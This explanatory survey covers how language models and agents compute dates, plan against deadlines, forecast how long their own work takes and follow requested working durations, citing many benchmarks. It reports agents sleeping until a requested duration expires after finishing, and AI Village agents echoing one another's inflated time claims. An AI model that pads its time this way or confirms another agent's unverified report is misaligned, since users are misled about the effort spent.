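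A tool helps only if the agent calls it. Sun and colleagues tested six models on 18 kinds of task, including date arithmetic with functions for adding days, counting them and finding the weekday. When told that tools were expensive, the Qwen3 models skipped necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones, and lost the most accuracy per skipped call on the hardest tasks. When Llama 3.3 70B was told to consider first whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it said it would call one but never produced a valid call. A date function takes almost no compute, so developers of agents that handle deadlines have little reason to discourage its use.

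### Checking several conditions at once

Some dates can't be found with a single calculation. Suppose Barack Obama is president of the United States, the year is a leap year, it is the last day of February, and it is a Monday. Obama was president in two leap years, 2012 and 2016. In 2012, February 29 was a Wednesday, so the date is February 29, 2016. If the last clue were "a Monday or a Wednesday", both dates would fit.

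For *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) generated 600 puzzles of this type, each with one to six valid dates. To solve a puzzle, a model had to find every valid date and add no others. GPT-5 solved 55.3% without tools, and none of the other 12 models solved more than 37%. One of the researchers, using a web browser, solved about 80% of a sample of 30.

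Wang and Dong then replaced clues that required outside knowledge with the relevant dates. In the example above, "Obama is president" would become "between January 20, 2009 and January 20, 2017". GPT-5's score rose to 84.7%, and about two-thirds of its failures disappeared. This supports Abbood and colleagues' finding about knowledge, with a much larger model than theirs.

Web search improved the results, but the models nearly always did even better with the dates written out. A code interpreter, which lets a model run programs, made GPT-5 slightly worse on the original clues. A program can test every day in a century against a list of conditions, but it can't supply a missing fact about when an event happened. That probably explains why code helped much more in SPAN than here, since SPAN's converter contained the information the model lacked.

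Real deadlines can have the same structure. The deadline in "Cancel free of charge up to three working days before arrival" depends on the arrival date, weekends and the hotel's local public holidays, and an agent may have to look up the holidays.

### What the tests leave out

A test question about the hotel hold would read: "It is 14:10 on Friday. The offer expires at 18:00 on Friday. How much time is left?" The question includes both times and makes it clear that they need comparing. In actual use, the agent has to find the current time, retrieve the deadline from a message sent on Wednesday, and think to compare them while it is doing something else.

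In *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) moved "now" along a timeline and had four models rate how close an event was. The ratings peaked at the new "now" and fell off on both sides, at least within 50 years, so the models did adjust to the change. However, the prompt stated the current time, and the question directed the model to it.

The time a model spends answering also doesn't count in these tests, so an answer of "25 minutes" is correct even if the model takes three minutes to produce it.

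A high score shows that a model can usually tell which of two stated times is earlier and how far apart they are. If such a model misses a deadline, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as an outdated clock reading or a forgotten task. In other experiments, models that compare dates almost perfectly have still given obsolete advice. Fitting several jobs in before a deadline is a planning problem, which has its own tests.

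Even 88% accuracy would be low for an agent that handles many deadlines. If its errors were independent, it would get ten calculations in a row right about 28% of the time, or about 60% with 95% accuracy. Accuracy in practice should be higher, because comparing two times on the same day is easier than most test questions. Exact-match scoring also ignores whether a calculated deadline is too early, which can make an agent give up an offer that is still open, or too late, which can make it let the offer lapse.

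## Building plans that meet deadlines

When a job has several tasks, each task has its own latest safe start, which a planner finds by working backwards from the deadline.

Suppose a student asks an assistant at 15:40 to plan the rest of a scholarship application that closes at 18:00. A translation agency needs 90 minutes to translate a certificate. The student needs the translation to fill in the form, which takes 40 minutes, and also has to collect bank statements (25 minutes) and write a cover letter (30 minutes), in any order. To finish the form by 18:00, the student must start it by 17:20. The translation has to be ready by then, so the agency must start by 15:50. In general, if D is the deadline and task i takes p_i minutes, its latest safe start is

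LS_i = min(D, LS_j for every task j that needs i) − p_i.

| Task | Duration | Earliest start | Latest safe start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (agency) | 90 min | 15:40 | 15:50 | 10 min |
| Form (needs the translation) | 40 min | 17:10 | 17:20 | 10 min |
| Bank statements | 25 min | 15:40 | 17:35 | 115 min |
| Cover letter | 30 min | 15:40 | 17:30 | 110 min |

Slack is how long a task can be delayed past its earliest start without endangering the deadline. The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another. Here it consists of the translation and the form, which together take 130 minutes, so the student can't finish sooner than that. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) uses the critical path to calculate the shortest possible total time, which a model's plan has to match to count as correct.

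The times in the table hold only if someone is always free to do each task, but the student can do only one thing at a time. At most ten minutes will be left after the form, so the statements and the letter both have to come before it. Together they take 55 minutes, so the student has to begin them by 16:25, and can easily do so while the agency is translating. A student who waits for the translation before doing the other three tasks will finish at 18:45.

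At 15:45 the agency writes that it needs 20 more minutes. The translation will now arrive at 17:30 and the form will be ready at 18:10. The critical path has grown to 150 minutes, but the deadline was only 140 minutes away at 15:40, so reordering the other tasks can't help. The same delay to the cover letter would have made no difference. A planner should notice the problem as soon as the delay exceeds the ten minutes of slack, because the student can still ask for an extension or look for a faster translator at 15:45, but not at 18:00.

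### Adding rules one at a time

Most real plans also involve shared people and equipment, so working backwards along one chain is not enough. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) measured how many rules nine models could follow at once. Its simplest problems have only ordering rules, such as "Task 3 must finish before Task 12 can start". A problem's level is the number of these rules it contains, so a level 200 problem has 200, none of which follows from the others. A harder set adds periods when a resource is unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines for individual tasks, and pairs of tasks that may not overlap. A third set uses the same kinds of rules in a plan for moving a data center. The models had one attempt at each problem, without tools.

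Even a level-1 data center problem takes some care. Two racks of servers need the same forklift, and the crew has to remove Rack 2 by minute 52. Shutting it down takes 26 minutes and removing it takes 20, so the shutdown must start by minute 6. Removing Rack 1 takes 40 minutes and can't begin before minute 27. If the crew removes Rack 1 first, the forklift is busy until minute 67 and Rack 2 misses its deadline.

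Jain and Wetter used ten problems per level and defined the breakpoint as the first level at which a model produced fewer than seven valid schedules.

| Model | Ordering rules only (five layers of tasks) | All kinds of rule | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | above 200 | above 200 | 95 |
| o3 | above 200 | above 200 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | above 200 | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |
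| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Jain and Wetter conclude that models fail because different kinds of rules interact, rather than because there are many rules. This explanation fits the results for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not those for the two best models. On a score that gives more weight to higher levels, o3 did slightly better with all the rules (0.93) than with ordering rules alone (0.89). It fell to 0.21 only on the data center problems. The breakpoints are also noisy, since a model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would still solve fewer than seven out of ten at about one level in 78.

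Missed deadlines and premature starts made up only 3% to 12% of the errors. GPT-5 and o3 mostly put tasks in the wrong order, while Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often let two tasks overlap when they weren't allowed to. The problems contain fewer deadlines than other constraints, so the low share of deadline errors doesn't show that models are especially careful with deadlines. One sample problem sets deadlines for only some of its 12 tasks but lists dozens of pairs that must not overlap.

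### Longer problems and different wording

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 problems involving factory jobs, projects, university timetables and nurses' rosters. The problems came from established collections in operations research, the mathematical study of planning, and a program turned each one into English. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, produced valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash came second with 29.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%. The average across the 13 models was 15.2%.

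GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the factory problems, in which each machine handles one job at a time, but only 22% of the projects in which tasks have fixed durations and share limited resources. Those projects have over 300 constraints on average, far more than most everyday plans.

Sharma and Sharma also tested altered versions of 470 of the problems. When they changed the names, the phrasing and the order of the rules together, GPT-5.5's score fell from 84.0% to 61.5%, although the schedules it had to find were the same. Changing only the order of the rules measurably altered how often five of the models broke them, but GPT-5.5 was not one of these. An agent that gets its deadlines from emails will receive them in whatever order and wording people used.

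These scores probably understate what the models can do, because Sharma and Sharma told them to print only the schedule and did not test extended reasoning, which greatly improves planning.

### Recognizing that no plan works

Neither of these benchmarks tests whether a model would notice that the agency's delay has made the 18:00 deadline impossible to meet. Jain and Wetter ran every problem through a scheduling program and discarded those with no valid schedule, so a model that always assumed a valid schedule existed would never be wrong. Sharma and Sharma asked for the shortest schedule or the one with the fewest penalties, rather than one that met a deadline.

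*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tests language models on 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. In one, a student has to print an admission card at a shop that opens at 8:00, which takes 10 minutes, and then travel 25 minutes to an exam. The student can arrive at 8:35 at the earliest, so a valid plan exists if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30. Of the 1,000 problems, 256 are impossible, many by a similarly narrow margin, though the obstacle may also be a budget or a quantity.

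| Model | Impossible problems recognized | Possible problems called impossible | Correct plans for possible problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2% | 2.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | 90.2% | 2.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 64.1% | 41.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, reasoning off | 0.8% | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B's answers seem to be largely guesses. It correctly labeled almost two-thirds of the impossible problems as impossible, but it also applied that label to two-fifths of the possible ones. An agent that did this would tell users to abandon deadlines they could still meet. With reasoning, the model made far fewer mistakes of both kinds. The smallest model in the table almost never labeled a problem impossible.

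GPT-6.1 Sol failed to recognize only one impossible problem, for which it gave a plan that was one taka (the currency of Bangladesh) over budget. Two of its plans for possible problems broke a firm rule about time. One scheduled an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test instead of the required 45, and the other brought a team back at 20:50, 20 minutes after the deadline. It did about equally well in English, with 97.4% of all answers correct, compared with 98.7% in Bangla.

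These results suggest that the best models of late 2026 can reliably detect when a short, fully stated plan won't work. However, every problem included instructions for how to answer if no plan existed. People who ask for help with an application seldom include these, so a model may be more likely to produce a plan even when none would work. The facts in these problems also stay fixed, whereas the agency's delay comes after the student has a workable plan.

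An impossible deadline is sometimes easy to spot because one chain of dependent tasks takes longer than the time left. When tasks share equipment, a deadline can be impossible even if every chain is short enough. To prove this, the planner has to rule out every possible schedule, and no known method does that quickly in all cases.

### Doing other things while something cooks

In the student's plan, the statements and the letter have to get done while the agency is translating. *ROBOTOUILLE* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of overlap in a simulated kitchen, where an agent makes sandwiches, burgers and soup one step at a time. In one set of tasks, the ingredients that need cooking are already cooked. In the other, the agent has to cook, fry or boil them, which takes several steps but continues while the agent does other things. A good plan is to put the burger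 on the stove first and cut the lettuce while it cooks. The agent fails if it takes more than 1.5 times the minimum number of steps, so the limit works like a deadline.

GPT-4o, the best of the four models in the main comparison, completed 47% of the tasks without delays and 11% of those with them. Part of this difference is due to the longer recipes in the tasks with delays. The first three tasks in each set have nearly the same recipes, except that the versions with delays add one ingredient that needs cooking or frying. On these tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 77% without delays to 30% with them. The extra ingredient also adds steps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting.

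Most failures with delays had little to do with timing. In 53% of them, the main problem was that the agent tried to put something on a stove, board or other station that was already occupied. In another 34%, it misunderstood the goal. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explained the kitchen's rules in more detail, the agent broke the one-item rule less often, but its success on the three easiest tasks rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance. The agent also assumed more often that meat on the stove was already cooked. A planner that made the same mistake with the scholarship would start the form as soon as the agency had accepted the certificate.

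Timing did affect the results, though. Agents that started the slow tasks first succeeded in 16% of attempts, compared with 6% for those that didn't. Only one of the 11 successful attempts used the fewest possible steps. The others wasted steps, for example by standing idle while food cooked.

Later scores are higher, but they come from different planning methods and usually looser limits. *ReCAP* (2025), in which the agent keeps a list of subtasks and updates it as it works, allows four times the minimum number of steps needed. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) allows three times the minimum. Under that limit, Qwen3-235B completed 31% of the tasks with delays using the original step-by-step method, 35% using ReCAP's, and 72% and 82% using two versions of a new method. The extra steps mattered because, on a recipe that needs at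 least 37, the average attempt took 57 to 76, depending on the method, and the original limit would have stopped it at 55.

In *HaReCAP* (2026), the newer Qwen3.5-27B reached about 75% without delays and about 50% with them, so the gap is smaller but still there. Part of the remaining gap may be specific to the simulator. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* found that many failures in this simulated kitchen came from low-level bookkeeping, and concludes that its poor results there don't reflect the difficulty of planning tasks in parallel.

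### Time zones and people's working hours

Parallel work was also harder for models in a test set outside the kitchen. In *TCP*, Ding, Yan and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 conversations in which two people plan a project with three tasks. The model has to work out the best schedule from what they mention, including time zones, lunch hours, compulsory breaks and days off. All five models that Ding and colleagues examined more closely did better when the tasks had to follow one another than when the two people could work at the same time.

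In one conversation, Sarah works from 11:00 to 19:00 Australian Eastern Standard Time, with lunch from 15:00 to 16:00. Suppose a colleague in Vienna needs four hours of her work by 18:00 Vienna time on a summer day. Vienna is eight hours behind her, so in Vienna time she has lunch from 07:00 to 08:00 and finishes work at 11:00. To fit in four working hours, she must start the task by 06:00. A planner that only subtracted four hours from the deadline would have her start at 14:00, three hours after her workday ends.

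OpenAI's o4-mini gave the right answer for 81.4% of the conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 71.4%. Both did worse on one-day projects, which depend on time zones and hours, than on week-long ones, which depend on weekdays and dates. Gemini scored 57.1% on the one-day projects and 85.6% on the week-long ones. Error rates were particularly high in conversations that mentioned New Zealand time, possibly because it is rarer in training data. But Ding and colleagues counted every failure against whatever time zone the conversation mentioned, so some of those errors may have had other causes.

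GPT-4.1 scored 10.2% when it answered directly and 57.7% when it first wrote out its reasoning. All these models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

### Handing the schedule to a solver

The obvious response to these results is to use a solver, rather than the language model itself, to search for a schedule. A solver is a program that takes a list of tasks and rules in a formal language and looks for the best arrangement, and it can often prove that no arrangement follows all the rules. For the scholarship, it would calculate a shortest total time of 130 minutes before the delay and 150 after it. The student has 140 minutes, so they could meet the deadline before the delay but not after it.

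In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) had models write programs for Google's CP-SAT solver to solve 300 of the SCHEDBench problems. This helped ten of the 13 models and made the other three worse.

| Model | Valid schedules, written directly | Valid schedules, with solver code | Solver attempts that failed to run |
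|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 12.0% | 74.3% |

The solver also made the valid schedules shorter, which matters as much for meeting a deadline as validity does. GPT-5.5's own valid schedules took a median of 36.7% longer than the best known schedule. With the solver, the median excess was zero.

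Many of the remaining failures come from writing the program. Sharma and Sharma designed a small language with seven kinds of statement, such as "this task comes before that one", and a fixed program that translates it for the solver. Using this language, Qwen3.5-27B produced valid schedules for 55.3% of the problems, about as many as the best model in the table, and its share of failed runs dropped to 16.0%.

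Even so, GPT-5.5 failed on almost half of the problems, although it had an excellent solver. Only 5% of its attempts failed to run, but another 42% ended with no schedule or with one that broke the original problem's rules. Sharma and Sharma note that a solver "optimizes only the formalization it receives", so if the model leaves out a rule, the solver will return a schedule that breaks it.

Translation seems to depend more on the variety of the rules than on their number. In the solver test in Sharma and Sharma's *SCHEDBench*, GPT-5.4 solved all 100 factory problems, which come from a collection with about 700 constraints per problem, most of them worded alike. It solved none of the 80 problems from one collection of nurses' rosters, which have only about 30 constraints each, but of many different kinds. A person's deadlines are more like the roster constraints, since one might be a closing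 time on a web page and another a remark in an email that the office shuts at noon on Fridays.

If the agent overlooks that remark, the solver's output won't show the omission. Sharma and Sharma could check every schedule against a formal statement of the original problem, which an agent working from emails doesn't have. Showing the user the list of deadlines and durations before running the solver would catch some omissions, but it would also interrupt the user.

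The solver also takes every duration as given, including the agent's forecasts of its own working time, which are often wrong. Its plan doesn't update when something changes later, so in the scholarship example the agent still has to read the agency's message at 15:45, change the 90 minutes to 110, and run the solver again.

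## Estimating and controlling how long its own work takes

To work out the latest it can safely start a task, an agent has to know how long the task will take. If it expects a hotel booking due by 18:00 to take twelve minutes when it takes four, it will start by 17:48 instead of 17:56, which does no harm. In a plan with several steps, the same threefold overestimate could make a feasible deadline look impossible. An underestimate makes the agent start too late.

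Estimating and controlling how long work takes involves three skills. Forecasting is predicting how long a task will take. Retrospection is estimating how long a run took after it ends. Duration-following is working for as long as the user asked, as in "keep improving this program for an hour". An agent can have the first two skills without the third. For example, it might correctly forecast that a task will take ten minutes and correctly report afterwards that it did, even though the user had asked it to spend an hour.

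### Forecasts for short tasks

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to predict how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, and then timed them. The tasks ranged from a "hello world" program to essays and a regular-expression engine, and the commercial models finished most of them in well under a minute. GPT-5's median prediction was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The averages were 7.0 and 4.4 times, which the paper reports in its headline figure as an overestimate of four to seven times.

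That figure applies to only two of the four models. The other two, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, are small open models that ran on local hardware. Their median forecasts were 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with how long the tasks took.

A model has little basis for forecasting how long its work will take, because it lacks information about its own speed. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip and 20 seconds on a home computer. Some providers now sell the same model at different speeds. GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at minimal reasoning effort to 3.8 times at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to the longer runs, which happened to bring the actual durations closer to the forecasts.

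A model could misjudge its own speed and still predict which of two tasks will take longer. The models were almost always right on randomly chosen pairs, but in those pairs one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then selected 26 harder pairs, on which the models scored between 46% and 58%, about the same as guessing. In 11 of these, the task labelled harder was quicker. For example, the FizzBuzz programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while the supposedly trivial task of swapping two variables took 20.3. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11, and the other models in 5 or 6.

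Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty. This is plausible, but 11 pairs are weak evidence for it. A model that guessed would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and if four models guessed, there would be a 12% chance of at least one scoring that low. In three of the pairs the durations differed by less than 5%, and in one of those three the listed times contradict the intended answer.

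### Forecasts for longer work

In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko extended the question to agents doing longer jobs with AgentTime, a set of 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including exam questions, programming, office work on a computer and research projects. They tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort. In one session, each agent predicted how long a task would take, and in another it did the task with no time limit. The timer ran outside the closed environment where the agent worked, so the agent could neither see nor change it.

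They measure errors by a typical factor, which they call the deviation. For each task, they divide the longer of the forecast and actual times by the shorter, and the deviation is the geometric mean of these factors. If an agent forecasts ten minutes for each of three tasks that take 5, 10 and 40 minutes, the factors are 2, 1 and 4, and the deviation is the cube root of 2 × 1 × 4, which is 2. A perfect forecaster would have a deviation of 1.

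| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Deviation | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 | 1.3 times too long |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 | 1.4 times too long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 | about 3 times too long |

All three agents gave longer forecasts for longer tasks, roughly in proportion. Sol's main problem is that it consistently overestimates, which a developer could reduce by dividing its forecasts by three. Rescaling wouldn't help much with Fable 5.1, because its forecasts are nearly right on average but individually are typically off by a factor of 2.6.

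Forecasts that are too short matter most for meeting deadlines. If each agent had allowed exactly the time it forecast, Fable 5.1 would have finished late on up to 37% of the tasks, Astra on up to 34% and Sol on up to 17%. Sol, the least accurate forecaster, would have missed the fewest deadlines, but it would have started much too early or turned down work it had time for.

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when similar ones have overrun before. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Models may overestimate because they start from how long people take and don't adjust far enough. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, changing "you" to "a skilled human professional" in the question made Fable 5's forecasts about four times longer and Sol's about three times longer. For rewriting LuaJIT, a fast implementation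 of the Lua programming language, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person. But on short tasks, where their forecasts were furthest off, neither model expected to be faster than a person.

A model can also seem good at forecasting because its usual guess happens to be close to its average run time. In another preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from scratch, and both forecast that almost every program would take about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real time. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close.

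### Minutes and tokens

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found the opposite bias when they asked models about budgets instead of minutes. They stopped recorded runs at every step and asked the model how much more it would need to finish, mostly in tokens. They tested five models in four settings, including a box-pushing puzzle and software repair, and underestimates were more common than overestimates in all 20 combinations. On runs that eventually failed, the models usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget.

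Both findings can be true of the same model, because a forecast in minutes also depends on how fast the model assumes it writes. Suppose a model expects to write 3,000 tokens at 10 a second, so it forecasts five minutes. If it actually writes 6,000 tokens at 50 a second, the job takes two minutes. The forecast is too long even though the model expected only half the tokens it wrote. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 post on the early AgentTime results, reports that agents tend to underestimate how fast they generate text. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and nobody has yet tested this explanation by collecting both forecasts for the same runs.

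### How new the finding was

The August post's headline result was that agents overestimate how long their work will take, by a factor of 3 for Fable 5 and 7 for Sol. A reader commented that this "has been shown before", citing Garikaparthi's similar figures and two earlier papers on models' awareness of time, but considered much of the analysis new, including the comparison of harnesses. The team replied that it knew all three papers and wanted to see whether their conclusions held for current coding agents on long jobs, since many of Garikaparthi's tasks take less than a few minutes. The team also mentioned BAGEN, a recent paper with the opposite conclusion about budgets.

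The reader was right about the main result. The longer tasks also showed that the error shrinks as jobs get longer, and that some multi-hour forecasts are about right. The size of the bias depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Sol's bias fell from 7 in August to about 3 in October, when the test set contained fewer short exam questions. The most clearly new part is duration-following, which the August post only announced as a plan.

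### Judging how long a finished run took

To test retrospection, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its finished runs of 23 tasks had taken, under five conditions with progressively less information. In the first, the agent could call a tool that gave the elapsed time. In the second, it had its finished session and its ordinary tools, and in the third, it had the same session with the tools turned off. In the fourth, the model received a reconstructed transcript outside its harness, and in the fifth, a transcript without timestamps or other explicit clues about time.

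With the elapsed-time tool, the answers were almost exact. They changed little over the next three conditions, in which Sol's deviation was as low as 1.07 and Fable 5.1's was around 1.4. Removing the clues raised the deviation to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable 5.1 and Astra. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies here, and gave an estimate only when asked again. Its initial response was reasonable, given the missing clues.

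The agents seem to work out how long a task took from what they can read. Many of them searched their own transcripts for clock readings, and removing the timestamps affected their estimates more than it should have if they had an inner sense of time.

However, the fifth condition removed the model's hidden reasoning as well as the clock readings, and hidden reasoning accounts for most of the time spent on an exam question. Ten of the 23 tasks were exam questions. On the other 13, the deviations were only 2.0 for Fable 5.1, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. So the models could still make a fair estimate for longer jobs, probably from the number and kind of steps in the transcript.

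Transcript length is a good guide to running time. In a preliminary study of 200 Claude Code runs, the number of visible events had a correlation of 0.91 with running time, slightly higher than the 0.86 for the agents' own estimates. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* calls the idea that models convert amounts of text into time the token-time hypothesis. According to the August post, the estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with running time after controlling for transcript length. The post takes this as a sign that agents track more than length, but those sessions still contained timestamps, which could explain the remaining correlation.

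The post also looks at AI Village, a project in which several agents have worked together on computers since April 2025. The agents reported their working time accurately when timestamps were present, but the gap between estimated and real time more than doubled across 6,070 pauses in which they had chosen to wait. They also copied one another's estimates, so agreement between them is poor evidence of elapsed time. After seeing another agent's estimate, an agent gave one within two minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one case, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

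### Working for a requested time

To test duration-following, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to work on the task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent attempted every task from scratch three times, once for each of three requested durations. The durations usually increased fourfold each time, as in 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. If an agent returned early, nobody told it to continue. The agents could check a clock at any time, so the experiment tested whether they used the requested time, not whether they could sense time passing.

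| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Early | Late | Deviation | Running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times longer |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times longer |

The last column is calculated from the slope of running time against requested time, both on logarithmic scales. An agent that doubled its running time whenever the requested time doubled would have a slope of 1, and one that ignored the request would have a slope of 0. The slopes within tasks were 0.90 for Astra, 0.58 for Sol and 0.24 for Fable 5.1. Making the requested time 16 times longer multiplies the running time by 16 to the power of the slope, which for Fable 5.1 is 16^0.24, or about 1.9.

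An agent's slope can be near 1 even when its deviation is large. On one optimization problem, Fable 5.1 worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Its slope was about 1 because its working time rose in proportion to the request, but its deviation was 2.8 because it always stopped far too early. A user could get the right duration from such an agent by asking for nearly three times as much, but this wouldn't work for an agent with a slope near 0, because its working time barely changes with the request.

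Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It overran on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after less than a third of the requested time. It adjusted to the requested time much better on open-ended work such as optimization and large programs, with a slope of 0.77, than on other tasks, where the slope was 0.16. This difference is understandable, since a model given 20 minutes for a multiple-choice question has little left to do once it finds the answer.

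Some of Fable 5.1's overruns came from checking the clock too late. In one run, when asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It then counted the 75 seconds from that reading and answered after fifteen minutes. A timestamp at the start of the task might have prevented part of the overrun, but the experiment didn't test that.

Most of Astra's misses were small. Of its 247 runs outside the 5% band, 226 were late, by a median of 15%. Most of the late runs were on the shortest requests, where the band is very narrow. For a 75-second request it ends at 78.75 seconds, so one slow step is enough to miss it.

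### Whether the model or the harness makes the difference

The comparison so far has Fable 5.1 in one harness and the GPT models in another. The August post had concluded that running time depended partly on the harness, because GPT models took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses of Fable 5.1 and Astra on 34 tasks, with requested times of up to 80 minutes.

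| Model and harness | Within 5% of the request | Deviation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 2.99 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 | 0.78 |

The Codex harness raised both models' slopes by about 0.15, but the gap between the models was about 0.7 in either harness. So the model matters far more than the harness for following a requested duration, even if the harness affects how many turns the model takes. The harness still matters for punctuality, since Astra was on time less than half as often in Claude Code as in Codex. Part of that drop may have come from the service that connected the models to the unfamiliar harnesses, because Astra was also on time less often when it used that service with Codex.

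The rest of the study supports narrower conclusions than its size suggests. Each agent ran once per task and requested duration, so a result for a single task could be due to chance, although the differences in the overall deviations are too large for that. The three agents come from two companies, and all used maximum reasoning effort, which makes short requests harder to meet. The study also tested only one wording. An agent told to work "for a full hour" is being asked to fill the time, and it might respond quite differently to "take about an hour" or "stop after an hour at most". Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours.

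### Sleeping until the time is up

An agent can return exactly on time without having worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 punctual Astra runs on tasks other than exam questions. In 11, the agent was still changing its result near the end or waiting for a job it needed. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 punctual runs. Fable 5.1 was working in all four of its punctual runs, but on one exam question it had the answer after about 20 seconds and kept checking the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

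Sleeping follows the instruction literally, and it may do less damage than making needless changes to a finished task. But the user waits longer for a result that was ready and may believe that the agent spent the time improving it. Returning early and saying so, or asking whether to continue, would be more useful. However, an agent that did this would score worse than one that slept if punctuality were the only measure.

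Extra time often did little to improve the score. Between the shortest and longest requested times, usually a sixteenfold difference, each agent's score stayed the same on nearly two-thirds of tasks, rose on 23% to 25%, and fell on the rest, roughly one in eight. Each score comes from a single run, so chance probably explains some of the rises as well as the falls. Many of these tasks are marked either right or wrong, so an agent that solves one quickly can't improve its score by working longer. On some tasks, though, stopping early lowered the score considerably. Fable 5.1 scored 36% on one computer task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

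### Stated limits on longer jobs

Extra time helps more when the work can always be improved. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each task had a time limit of 4 to 18 hours and no point at which the work counted as finished. They ran six models at the full limits and at fractions as small as 1/128, which is under four minutes for an eight-hour task.

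| Model | Share of the limit used, shortest limit | Share used, full limit | Score at 1/128 of the limit | Score at 1/8 | Score at the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 86% | 2.9% | 22.1% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 95% | 8.1% | 27.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 75% | 2.3% | 14.4% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 95% | 6.7% | 26.6% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 56% | 1.1% | 6.6% | 12.4% |
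| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 74% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 11.8% |

(Shares above 100% arise because the harness checked the limit only between turns.)

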